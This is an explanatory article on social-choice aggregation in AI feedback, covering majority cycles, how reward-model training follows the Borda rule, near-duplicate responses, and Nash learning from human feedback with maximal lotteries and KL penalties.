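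Other gaps are harmless because, as Brandt and Brandl point out, a lottery remains maximal whatever the margins between alternatives that it never draws. If there are 30 alternatives and the support contains three, developers need only 84 of the 435 pairs to confirm that the lottery is maximal, three within the support and 81 between the support and the other alternatives. Developers don't know the support in advance, but they can compute a lottery from the data they have and then collect comparisons for any of these pairs that are missing.

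## How often do majority cycles occur in elections and in AI feedback?

A maximal lottery randomises only when there is no Condorcet winner. This seems to be rare in political elections. Brandl and colleagues cite a review of 37 empirical studies from 1955 to 2009, in which William Gehrlein and Dominique Lepelley concluded that Condorcet's paradox "probably is not a widespread phenomenon". In 2001, however, Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard published an example of the paradox from a large electorate.

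### Simulated elections

How often majority cycles occur in simulations depends on how the voters' preferences are generated. The simplest model, impartial culture, gives each voter a random ranking, with every ranking equally likely. In the spatial model common in political science, voters and alternatives are points in a space, and voters prefer the alternatives closest to them. Brandt and Seedig's 2014 simulations used a spatial model with 15 voters. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) instead treated every division of the electorate among the six possible rankings of three alternatives as equally likely.

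| How preferences arise | Alternatives | Elections without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| Random rankings, very many voters | 3 | 8.8% |
| Random division among the six rankings | 3 | about 6% |
| Spatial model, 15 voters | 3 | 2% |
| Random rankings | 7 | up to 37% |
| Spatial model, 15 voters | 50 | 41% |

Random rankings overstate cycles because they describe a population that is evenly split on every pair of alternatives, so chance alone decides each majority. With 10,000 voters, chance typically moves the result of a pairwise vote by about half a percentage point, which would almost never overturn a 52–48 majority. In a large population, then, even slight shared leanings determine the majorities, which usually don't form a cycle. However, a population divided equally among the three rankings of the small cycle would produce cycles more often than impartial culture does, almost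 every time.

The number of alternatives matters at least as much. A Condorcet winner has to beat two rivals when there are three alternatives, and 49 when there are 50. Elections with a handful of candidates are therefore a poor guide to how often cycles occur in feedback on language models, which can give a huge number of responses to the same prompt.

### Votes on language models

Researchers use the word "intransitive" for several things in AI feedback. A population can have a majority cycle even when each member's preferences are consistent. A single annotator can prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, and so can a language model that developers use as a judge in place of people. Of these, only the majority cycle reflects disagreement between people, which a maximal lottery is meant to settle.

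The largest public source of human votes is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports a cycle in one of its datasets among three early open models, RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-snoozy. The dataset still has a Condorcet winner, so a maximal lottery over its models would pick that winner despite the cycle.

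Recorded votes may also show a cycle because there are too few of them. Suppose 52% of people prefer x to y, 52% prefer y to z and 54% prefer x to z, so the true majorities form no cycle. If 101 different people compare each pair, the results will show a cycle about 18% of the time. With 10,000 people per pair, this would practically never happen. If people were evenly split on all three pairs, the chance would be 25% however many took part. This is much higher than the 8.8% for random rankings because separate groups judge each pair, which makes the three results independent.

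*Game Arena* (2026) shows the same effect with eight language models playing Werewolf, a game of deception. Samples of 1,000 games contained about two cycles on average, while the full dataset contained none. Sampling noise works the same way in these game results as it does in preferences.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) tests whether this kind of noise could explain the pattern of Arena votes. It starts with 57,477 comparisons among 64 models, drops ties and rarely compared pairs, and keeps 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. It then fits a Bradley–Terry model, which rules out cycles by giving each model a single score, and uses it to simulate the votes 2,000 times. The real votes fit Bradley–Terry worse than chance would explain, with a p-value of 0.046 when each pair needs at least 50 votes and 0.008 when each needs at least 200.

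But votes can depart from the Bradley–Terry model without forming a majority cycle. If x beats y with 60% of the votes and y beats z with 60%, the model predicts that x beats z with 69%. If x gets only 65% against z, no set of scores fits all three results exactly, and the mismatch counts as a cyclic component. There would be a majority cycle only if x lost to z.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, traced much of the mismatch to closely related models. They used about 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Llama 3 70B, for example, beat its smaller sibling Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 votes without ties, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. To allow for this, Bakshi and colleagues multiplied the difference between two models' scores by a factor for how closely related they are:

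log-odds that i beats j = k · (score of i − score of j)

The estimated value of k was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same developer, compared with 1 for unrelated models. Since k is always positive, it changes the size of a majority but never which model has it. So although the corrected statistical model fits the votes better, it still allows no majority cycles.

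They also tried models that allow cycles, but these were barely better at predicting votes not used to fit them. This is the best evidence here that majority cycles between whole language models are rare or weak, because noise in one set of votes doesn't help to predict another.

Arena results are weaker evidence about responses to a single prompt because they average over many prompts, so opposite cycles on different prompts can cancel out. Averaging can also create a cycle. If everyone agrees on the ranking for each prompt, but the ranking is x, y, z on a third of the prompts, y, z, x on another third and z, x, y on the rest, the averages form a cycle although no single prompt has one.

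None of these studies measures how often people's majority preferences among responses to one prompt form a cycle, and ordinary training data contains too few judgements to find out. Telling a 55–45 majority from an even split takes several hundred judgements per pair, and a cycle involves at least three pairs. Halpern and colleagues point out that real feedback covers only a small share of the possible comparisons, made by a small group of people.

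Some researchers use preference models that allow cycles anyway. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) add a cyclic term to the usual difference between two scores. They report that this improved a model based on the small language model Gemma-2B-it by 1.23% on RewardBench 2, a test of how well such models judge responses. The added term may help for reasons other than majority cycles, and they report particularly good results on ties. They cite earlier work for the claim that human preferences are often cyclic, but don't measure a rate themselves.

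### Inconsistent annotators

That earlier work includes Amos Tversky's 1969 research on intransitive choices by individuals. To measure how often today's annotators make such choices, a study would have to show the same person all three pairs from a set of three responses, preferably more than once. Neither the Arena studies nor Huang and colleagues do this.

Repetition matters because a careless annotator can look like one with cyclic preferences. If an annotator has a consistent ranking but marks the wrong response in 10% of comparisons, about 9% of sets of three responses will show a cycle. If an annotator answers at random, 25% will.

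Random mistakes of this kind do little harm to a maximal lottery. If every annotator marks the wrong response 10% of the time, a 60–40 majority becomes 58–42, and every other margin also shrinks to 80% of its true size. The ratios between margins stay the same, so the lottery does too, but developers need more comparisons to estimate it.

Cycles can also come from habits that annotators share. Annotators might choose between x and y by accuracy, between y and z by tone, and between z and x by length. If most of them do this, the majorities can form a cycle even though the annotators agree with each other on every pair. More data would not remove the cycle, and the lottery would then randomise when there is no disagreement between people to settle.

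### Language models as judges

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured inconsistent preferences directly in language models acting as judges. Their paper, *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions with responses from many models. They chose four groups of three models and had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare the responses. Each judge compared every pair twice in each order, for a total of 9,660 judgements per group. The table gives the share of instructions on which the judge's averaged preferences were inconsistent.

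| Quality of the three models | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| One clearly best, the other two close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Two close, one clearly worst | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's rates are not far below the 25% that random answers would produce. A major cause is position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Changing the order of the responses changed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences on more than 96% of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo was much less sensitive to order, but it was sometimes inconsistent even on instructions where order made no difference, so position bias can't be the only cause.

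Averaging over both orders, instead of picking one at random, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's inconsistencies by 17% to 44%. Giving the judge a checklist helped slightly. Asking it to reason step by step reduced position bias but made its preferences more inconsistent, and so did letting it declare ties.

These rates are not reliable estimates for current judges, let alone for people. Both models are several generations old, and the large gap between their rates suggests that the rate depends heavily on the judge. Random errors in only 4% to 9% of comparisons would also produce rates like GPT-4-Turbo's.

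The inconsistencies mostly disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over instructions. Among 20 models, which form 1,140 groups of three, they found no majority cycles with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They did find smaller departures from what a single score per model would predict. GPT-4-Turbo rated its own responses level with GPT-4o's and preferred GPT-4o's to Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time. If each model had a single score, GPT-4-Turbo would also have preferred its own responses to Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time, but the figure was 72%.

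### The theorem on near-certain cycles

Liu and colleagues prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. They assume at least three annotators, each of whom independently ranks all the responses without ties. Each response has a weight between two fixed positive numbers. An annotator's ranking is filled from the top by random draws, and the chance of drawing a response is its weight divided by the total weight of the responses not yet ranked. If all the weights are equal, the model is impartial culture.

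For a panel of fixed size, they show that

probability of at least one cycle ≥ 1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂·n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The proof divides the responses into separate groups of three. Each group has at least some fixed chance of forming a cycle, and what happens in one group is independent of the others. With three annotators and equal weights, that chance is 1/18, so the chance that no group forms a cycle is (17/18)^(n/3). This guarantees a cycle with a probability of at least 44% for 30 responses and 99.7% for 300. The true probabilities are higher, because many other sets of three could also form cycles.

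A cycle can exist alongside a Condorcet winner, so Liu and colleagues also prove that such a winner becomes unlikely as n grows. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its probability shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for three annotators and 1/n for any even number of annotators.

A rough calculation explains the rate for three annotators. Suppose there are 10,000 responses and every annotator ranks a particular one about 100th, at the edge of the top 1%. On average, any two annotators will both prefer about one other response to it. A response ranked much lower by all three would almost certainly lose to another response. The chance that a given response is in the top 1% of all three rankings is one in a million, so the chance that any of the 10,000 is there is about 1%, or 1/√10,000.

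However, these cycles come from the small size of the panel, not from the preferences of the population it represents. In this model, the share of people who prefer response i to response j is λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), which is the Bradley–Terry model with the logarithms of the weights as scores. A reward model could therefore represent the population's preferences perfectly.

Suppose one response has a weight of 10 and 1,000 rivals each have a weight of 1. About 91% of people would prefer the first response to any given rival. But each rival has a 2.3% chance of beating it in a majority vote of three people, so on average 23 of the 1,000 would do so. With a panel of 101 people, there is practically no chance that any rival would win.

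So the theorem doesn't show that public opinion about AI responses is cyclic. Liu and colleagues show that a Condorcet winner still becomes unlikely if fewer than half of the panel have arbitrary preferences, but this result also assumes that the panel stays small while the number of responses grows. To show that a population has cycles, we would need evidence that groups within it rank the responses differently, in a pattern like that of the small cycle.

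Real panels are often small, as the theorem assumes, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that annotators typically rank only a few responses to each prompt, not thousands. The errors of a model fitted to their judgements depend on how well it generalises as well as on panel size.

If enough of the responses are paraphrases of each other, a small panel's majorities could also easily form cycles over wording alone. A cycle among different answers, such as helping, helping with a warning and refusing, would matter much more to the person asking.

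## What does ordinary reward-model training do instead?

A reward model and a maximal lottery can disagree even when majority preferences form no cycle. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows this with an example of five voters and three colours.

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 2 | red, green, blue |
| 3 | blue, red, green |

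Three of the five voters put blue first. Blue beats each of the other colours by 3 to 2, so the maximal lottery picks it with certainty. The Borda rule elects red, which gets 7 votes in total (5 against green and 2 against blue), while blue gets 6 and green gets 2. A reward model trained on these voters' judgements also ranks red first, because fitted Bradley–Terry scores put responses in the same order as their Borda scores.

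### Why fitted scores follow the Borda rule

Suppose that developers have unlimited judgements on one prompt, that annotators compare every pair of responses equally often, and that each response can have any score. Let P(y,z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z, let r(y) be the score of y, and let σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), so that the model predicts a share of σ(r(y) − r(z)). Fitting the scores means minimising

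L(r) = −(the sum of P(y,z) · ln σ(r(y) − r(z)) over all ordered pairs of different responses)

The proof has four steps.

1. The pair y and z contributes two terms to L, one for the annotators who prefer y and one for those who prefer z. The derivative of these two terms with respect to r(y) simplifies to σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y,z), the predicted share minus the actual share.
2. At the minimum, these differences must add up to zero for each y. The sum of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over all rivals z therefore equals the sum of P(y,z), which is y's Borda score divided by the number of voters.
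3. Add 1/2 to both sides, as if y had also tied with itself. The left side is now f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z. This function f is the same for every response.
4. Since σ is strictly increasing, so is f. A response therefore has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

In the colour example, the fitted scores are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green.

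| Comparison | Voters who prefer the first colour | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| red over green | 100% | 82% |
| red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| blue over green | 60% | 78% |

The totals match, as step 2 requires. Red's two shares add up to 140% in both columns, and blue's add up to 120%. But the model predicts the wrong majority between red and blue, because it has to fit three comparisons with only one score per colour.

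Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 2 to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied the result to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who made the judgement. They show that training combines judgements from different contexts by the Borda rule.

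The theorem covers the order of the scores, but the trained policy also depends on the KL penalty. If the three colours start with equal probabilities, training with β = 1 gives red 51%, blue 38% and green 11%. With a weaker penalty (β = 10), red gets about 95%. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) points out that without any penalty, RLHF always picks the response with the highest Borda score.

### What changes with real data

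Even with unlimited data, the scores may not be finite. If every annotator preferred red to everything else, raising red's score would always improve the fit. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a small penalty for large scores. The penalty adds a multiple of r(y) to the left side of step 2, but that side still increases with r(y), so the order stays the same.

Missing comparisons can change the model's ranking. If nobody compares red with green, the model can fit the other two pairs exactly by putting blue first and giving red and green equal scores, although all five voters prefer red to green. Real datasets lack far more comparisons, because developers often generate a new pair of responses for each judgement. A response may therefore appear in only one comparison, and the model has to estimate its score from similar responses.

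Reducing the labels to majority votes also changes the rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, the developers of many prominent systems collect several judgements on each pair and train only on the majority's choice. Every P(y,z) is then 1 or 0, so the sum in step 2 counts the contests a response wins, and the reward model ranks responses by Copeland's rule. Blue wins two contests, red wins one and green wins none, so blue comes first, as it does with a maximal lottery. In a cycle of three, each alternative wins once and all three tie.

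*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) likens reward-model training in general to finding a Copeland winner. The comparison fits training on majority labels, but training on individual judgements leads to the Borda rule. Majority labels from small panels are unreliable. If 40% of a large population prefer red to blue, a majority of three randomly chosen annotators will prefer red about 35% of the time.

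*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects pairwise majorities and elects Condorcet winners when each pair of responses is judged only once. But the "majority" for each pair is then just one annotator's opinion, so this doesn't mean that the model follows the majority of the population.

### When the model can't score each response freely

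A real reward model computes scores from features of the text, so changing one response's score changes others too. The model can therefore violate even a unanimous preference, which the Borda rule never does.

Suppose a reward model scores responses only by detail and warmth, with one weight for each, and annotators see three prompts equally often. The two responses differ by one unit of detail on the first prompt and by one unit of warmth on the second. On the third, response y is 0.05 units more detailed than response z and 0.1 units less warm. 80% of the annotators like both qualities but care three times as much about detail as about warmth, and the other 20% dislike both equally.

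Everyone prefers y to z. The 80% value the extra detail more than the lost warmth, and the 20% prefer less warmth. But the best-fitting weights are about 1.55 for detail and 1.09 for warmth, which put y's score about 0.03 below z's. The judgements on the first two prompts each split 80–20, which doesn't reveal that the majority cares much more about detail than warmth. The judgements on the third prompt do reveal this, but its responses are so similar that it has little effect on the weights.

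*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proves that the problem extends beyond the Bradley–Terry model. When scores are weighted sums of fixed features, a broad family of fitting methods can rank a response below one that every annotator likes less. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a case in which these methods also fail to produce the majority ranking, even though some choice of weights would produce it. Halpern and colleagues add that later work showed more flexible models can also violate unanimous preferences.

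Dong and colleagues divide a reward model's error into two parts. One comes from features too coarse to tell responses apart, and the other from preferences that no set of scores can fit, such as a cycle. More detailed features reduce the first part but can increase the second by exposing cycles. In their experiments, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. But extra features can't make the best possible fit worse if the model can leave them unused, so the increase probably comes from limited data or from restrictions on the fitted scores.

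### Near-duplicate responses

Borda scores are averages over the rivals that annotators see, so they depend on how many versions of each response are in the data. In the colour example, red leads only because it does so well against green. If developers draw the colours for each comparison independently, blue overtakes red when green makes up less than 20% of the draws.

With one response for each colour, green's share is 33%. If the data instead contain four wordings of the blue answer, with voters evenly split between any two of them, green's share falls to 17%. Red now gets 5 votes against green and 2 against each wording of blue, for a total of 13. Each wording of blue gets 3 against red, 3 against green and 2.5 against each of the other three wordings, for a total of 13.5. Blue moves into first place although nobody's opinion of the colours has changed.

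Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard reward-model training has this weakness however similar the copies are. They also demonstrate it with answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". The language model GPT-4o mini wrote the answers and simulated three types of annotators, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original data scored answers about romance highest. When the researchers added near-copies of some answers to the data, the resulting reward model scored answers about art highest.

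Their remedy weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. Near-copies then share one response's weight. In the Paris test, this kept the average scores for the three topics roughly the same with and without the copies.

Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from a single staged example how often copies cause trouble in practice. The weights also depend on how developers measure the distance between two texts. The weighted model still ranks responses by average success, so if the three colours had equal weights, it would put red first. Exact clones don't affect maximal lotteries, but near-copies can change them sharply when a majority is narrow.

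### The colour experiments

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the difference by training a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, on the preferences of invented voters. They used the version that hadn't been trained to follow instructions. The prompt asked for the model's favourite colour and listed the permitted answers. For each population of voters, they generated 2,048 comparisons, each by drawing two colours and one voter and recording which colour that voter preferred.

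The experiment used three copies of Gemma. One was trained as a reward model, and a second was trained to score highly on that reward model using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The third was trained with self-play preference optimisation (SPO), which rewards a response for beating the model's other responses and should lead to a maximal lottery.

| Voters | Reward model and PPO | SPO |
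|---|---|---|
| The five voters, three colours | red almost always | blue almost always |
| The five voters, without green | blue almost always | blue almost always |
| Three voters in a cycle | one colour every time (green in the reported run) | each colour about a third of the time |

All three results agree with the theory. Removing green reverses the reward model's choice because blue then beats red by 3 to 2 in the only comparison left. In the cycle, the three colours should get equal scores. But a random sample of comparisons will usually give one of them a slight lead, and without a KL penalty the policy puts all its probability on that colour.

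The results confirm that both methods can do what the mathematics predicts when there are only two or three one-word answers. They don't show how the methods compare on open-ended questions answered by real people. The two training runs also differed in more than the voting rule:

- SPO used the exact shares of voters in the data who preferred each colour, while PPO had to rely on a learned reward.
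- SPO ran for 30 passes over the data, and PPO for four.
- To help SPO explore, the researchers replaced 10% of its responses with colours drawn at random and rewarded it for varied answers.

The reward for variety matters most in the cycle, where the maximal lottery gives each colour an equal chance. Rewarding varied answers also pushes a policy towards equal chances, so this experiment can't separate the two effects. A cycle with unequal margins would be a better test, because a reward for variety alone wouldn't produce a maximal lottery of, for example, 50% red, 20% green and 30% blue.

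Both runs set the KL penalty to zero, though RLHF normally includes one. With a penalty, the reward-trained model would not have given red nearly all the probability in the first experiment or settled on one colour in the cycle. Maura-Rivero and colleagues reply that a penalty only pulls the policy back towards the original model, whose probabilities were never meant to reflect what people want. They compare that model to a random dictatorship among the people who wrote its training text, where those who wrote more have more weight.

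They present the first two experiments as a test of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which here means that adding green shouldn't change the choice between red and blue. A maximal lottery passes this test easily, because blue is the Condorcet winner with or without green. Copeland's rule would pass it too. Green is directly below red in all five rankings, which makes it a clone of red. In the three-voter cycle, a maximal lottery would fail the same test, because removing any colour makes one of the other two certain to win.

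### Is a broadly acceptable answer better?

Halpern and colleagues describe the case for the Borda rule, which favours responses that do fairly well against most others and so tends to choose a compromise that no group strongly dislikes. Red is such a compromise, since all five voters rank it first or second, while two rank blue last. If the three voters who prefer blue would be almost as happy with red, and the other two can't stand blue, choosing red is better for the group. The usual objection is that the rule favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

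However, a low ranking doesn't always show strong dislike, because it depends on which other options are available. If green is a colour that everyone finds ugly, the two voters who rank blue below it must strongly dislike blue. If green is a slightly worse version of red, they may only mildly prefer red to blue. The rankings and Borda scores are identical in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a response's Borda score is its average percentile in the annotators' rankings of the candidates. With a language model, the candidates are whatever responses the developers sampled, so a response's percentile may be a poor measure of how strongly people feel about it.

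If annotators disagree only through random variation that affects all responses in the same way, the Borda rule ranks responses by their average value to annotators. The order can be very different when some responses divide people more than others. In a simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the alternatives were numbers between 0 and 1. Numbers below 0.8 were worth their own value to everyone, while the rest were worth twice their value to half the annotators and nothing to the other half. Each number's average value was therefore the number itself, so 1 had the highest average. But the Borda rule ranks the numbers just below 0.8 highest and puts 1 level with 0.45, and the fitted scores closely followed that ranking. Whether this is a fault depends on whether a large benefit to half the users justifies giving the other half nothing.

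Maximal lotteries share some of the Borda rule's problems. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot, most of whose users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. The reward model learns to leave this information out, although the students who need it could lose far more than the others gain. With only two options, showing the information or omitting it, a maximal lottery would also follow the majority.

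A compromise can also be harmful when annotators disagree because they were given different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer.

| Judgements used for training | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with annotators on helpfulness |
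|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Combining the judgements produced a model nearly as good at judging helpfulness as the first, but it still preferred the harmful answer a quarter of the time. The researchers also trained a model to estimate a range of possible scores for each response. Judging responses by the low end of that range reduced that rate to 13.4%, with 66.2% agreement on helpfulness. Unlike the Borda rule or a maximal lottery, this method treats disagreement as a reason for caution.

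The Borda rule also gives annotators a reason to lie, even when there is a Condorcet winner. If two of the three voters who prefer blue falsely claim to prefer green to red, red's total falls from 7 to 5, and blue wins with 6. With a maximal lottery, they would have no need to lie, because blue wins anyway.

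## How can a language model be trained towards a maximal lottery?

Training a reward model to give each response its own score leads to the Borda rule. To reach a maximal lottery, developers can replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses to a prompt and predicts the share of people who would choose the first. They then train the language model so that no other policy would win more than half of the comparisons against it.

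Munos, Valko and colleagues proposed this approach in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) and called it NLHF. The name refers to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In the margin game, two players are in equilibrium exactly when each plays a maximal lottery.

A preference model can represent a majority cycle, because its predictions for different pairs don't have to fit one ranking. Its predictions also depend less on which responses the developers compared. In the example with five voters and three colours, the reward model switches from red to blue when green becomes rare in the data. A preference model with enough data predicts that 60% of the voters prefer blue to red, whether or not green is rare. With limited data, it will still be more accurate for the kinds of responses that annotators compared often.

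### Why the solution is a maximal lottery

Take one prompt with finitely many possible responses. Let P(y,z) be the share of people who prefer y to z, with P(y,y) = 1/2. Let P(π,π′) be the average of P(y,z) when y comes from policy π and z comes independently from policy π′. NLHF looks for the policy with the highest guaranteed win rate:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π,π′)

Suppose for now that nobody is undecided. The proof has three steps.

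1. The margin is M(y,z) = P(y,z) − P(z,y) = 2·P(y,z) − 1, so P(y,z) = 1/2 + M(y,z)/2.
2. Averaging over the draws gives P(π,π′) = 1/2 + (π^T M π′)/2. Halving a number and adding a constant don't change which policy is best, so the solution also maximises the minimum of π^T M π′.
3. The margin game has a value of zero. A solution therefore has π^T M π′ ≥ 0 for every π′, which is the definition of a maximal lottery. Conversely, every maximal lottery guarantees at least zero, and no policy can guarantee more, so every maximal lottery is a solution.

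If there are many prompts and the policy can have any distribution for each one, the problem can be solved separately for each prompt, and each solution is a maximal lottery. A real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so it can only approximate this.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues extend the result to people who like two responses equally. Suppose that a share s prefers y, a share t prefers z, and the rest are undecided. If the undecided annotators choose at random, the recorded share for y is

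s + (1 − s − t)/2 = 1/2 + (s − t)/2

Since s − t is the margin, this is the formula from step 1, and the solution is still a maximal lottery. For example, if 20% prefer y, 15% prefer z and 65% are undecided, y gets 52.5% of the recorded choices.

The assumption fails if undecided annotators tend to pick whichever response they see first. Developers can correct for that by randomising the order, but this doesn't correct for some other habits, such as picking the longer response. If 60% of the undecided annotators pick z because it is longer, y's share falls to 46%, and the preference model learns the wrong majority.

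### What the KL penalty changes

Like ordinary RLHF, NLHF normally includes a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy μ. One reason is that the preference model is most reliable for responses like those in its training data. With a penalty of strength τ, the first player's payoff becomes

P(π,π′) − τ · KL(π,μ) + τ · KL(π′,μ)

Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy. To find it, suppose that the opponent plays the equilibrium policy π. The best reply q maximises

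the sum over y of q(y) · [P(y,π) − τ · ln(q(y)/μ(y))]

where P(y,π) is the win rate of response y against π. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't help, so P(y,π) − τ · ln(q(y)/μ(y)) must be the same for every y. Solving for q(y), and using the fact that π is its own best reply, gives

π(y) is proportional to μ(y) · e^(P(y,π)/τ)

The policy in ordinary RLHF has the same form, but with a fixed score for each response in place of the win rate. The win rate is measured against the policy itself, so it changes as the policy changes.

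Suppose that red beats green, green beats blue and blue beats red, each with two-thirds of the votes. If the three majorities are equal, they can't be larger than this when every voter has a consistent ranking. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) gives an example in which all three are unanimous, which would require voters whose own preferences are circular. The maximal lottery gives each colour a probability of 1/3. If the reference policy favours red and τ is 0.1, the equilibrium is quite different from this lottery.

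| Colour | Reference policy | Win rate against the equilibrium | Equilibrium with τ = 0.1 | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 60% | 47.0% | 47.5% | 33.3% |
| Green | 20% | 48.0% | 17.4% | 33.3% |
| Blue | 20% | 55.0% | 35.2% | 33.3% |

A policy that always answers blue would win 55% of comparisons against this equilibrium, so the equilibrium is not a maximal lottery. Ordinary RLHF would leave the reference probabilities unchanged. NLHF moves them part of the way towards equal shares, and moves them further when the penalty is weaker. With τ = 0.01, the three probabilities are about 34%, 31% and 35%.

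The penalty also changes the result when there is no cycle. With two responses, training multiplies the odds of x against y by e^((P(x,y) − 1/2)/τ). If 60% of people prefer x and the reference policy gives each response a probability of 50%, x ends up with 73% when τ = 0.1, whereas a maximal lottery would give it 100%.

How far the equilibrium can fall short of a maximal lottery depends on which answers the reference policy tends to give. A rival could draw from the reference policy and keep only answers of a certain type, such as refusals. If the reference policy gives such answers with probability q, the rival's penalty is τ · ln(1/q), and its win rate against the equilibrium policy can exceed 50% by at most that penalty. With τ = 0.008, the value in the main experiment by Munos and colleagues, a type of answer that the reference policy gives 1% of the time can win at most 53.7% of comparisons.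 For an answer with a probability of 10^−28, which is possible for a specific paragraph of text, the limit is above 100% and so rules nothing out. Training with a KL penalty therefore aims for a policy that is hard to beat with answers the reference policy might have given, which is a weaker goal than a maximal lottery.

### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues' main algorithm is Nash-MD. (MD stands for mirror descent, a family of optimisation methods that includes multiplicative weights.) Each round has three steps, with a step size η:

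1. Mix the current policy π with the reference policy to get an opponent m, where m(y) is proportional to π(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ).
2. Find the win rate P(y,m) of every response against this opponent.
3. Set the new π(y) in proportion to m(y) · e^(η·P(y,m)).

In the colour example with η = 1, the first round starts from the reference policy and changes the probability of red from 60% to 59.9%, blue from 20% to 21.4%, and the third colour from 20% to 18.7%. Blue gains because it beats red, the most common answer.

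Plain multiplicative weights can move in ever wider circles around the solution of a cycle, so that only the average of all the lotteries converges. Nash-MD avoids this by pulling the policy towards the reference in every round. With a suitable decreasing step size, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the latest policy after T rounds is at most

8 / (τ² · (T + 1))

Developers can therefore keep the latest version of the model and discard the earlier ones. But the guarantee gets worse as the penalty gets weaker. For a divergence of 0.01, the formula requires about 80,000 rounds with τ = 0.1 and 12.5 million with τ = 0.008. The theorem also assumes that the algorithm can update the probability of every response separately. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that it also assumes the preference model is already known. Ye and colleagues later analysed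 the case where the learner has to pick the preference model from a finite set, using either a fixed dataset or new comparisons.

A language model has too many responses for these steps, so the practical version samples. The model writes one response y, and a mixture of the current and reference policies writes another, y′, token by token. Training then makes y more likely if

P(y,y′) − 1/2 − τ · ln(π(y)/μ(y))

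is positive, and less likely if it is negative. The developers choose the weight of the reference policy in the mixture separately from τ. If the weight is zero, the model competes against itself. If it is 100%, the model only learns to beat the model it started from. The convergence theorem doesn't cover this version, because it takes a single small step where Nash-MD solves for the best new policy, and because a network can't adjust each response separately.

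### Results on summaries

Munos and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts from a dataset called TL;DR. They trained a preference model and a reward model, each with 3 billion parameters, on 92,820 human comparisons. The preference model agreed with human judgements on about 78% of test pairs at its best, and the reward model on about 76%. They then used these models to train a smaller model for 10,000 steps. They had Google's PaLM 2 Large judge 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of policies.

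| Weight of the reference policy in the opponent | Win rate against RLHF | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (self-play) | 48.9% | 98.3% |
| 12.5% | 59.8% | 98.2% |
| 25% | 51.9% | 98.9% |
| 37.5% | 56.1% | 98.7% |
| 50% | 50.1% | 98.5% |
| 62.5% | 43.6% | 98.2% |
| 75% | 28.4% | 96.5% |
| 100% (starting model only) | 14.8% | 94.3% |

Each figure has a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points. The RLHF model beat the starting model 99% of the time, so it was a strong baseline.

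The 59.8% figure is the best-known result for NLHF, and the review *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) still quotes it. But it comes from the best of several settings. The next setting up, at 25%, barely beats RLHF, and plain self-play doesn't beat it. The preference model was also slightly more accurate than the reward model, and the researchers chose each method's KL penalty separately. They point out that a fair comparison is difficult, and they present the experiment as evidence that NLHF works in practice, not proof that it is better.

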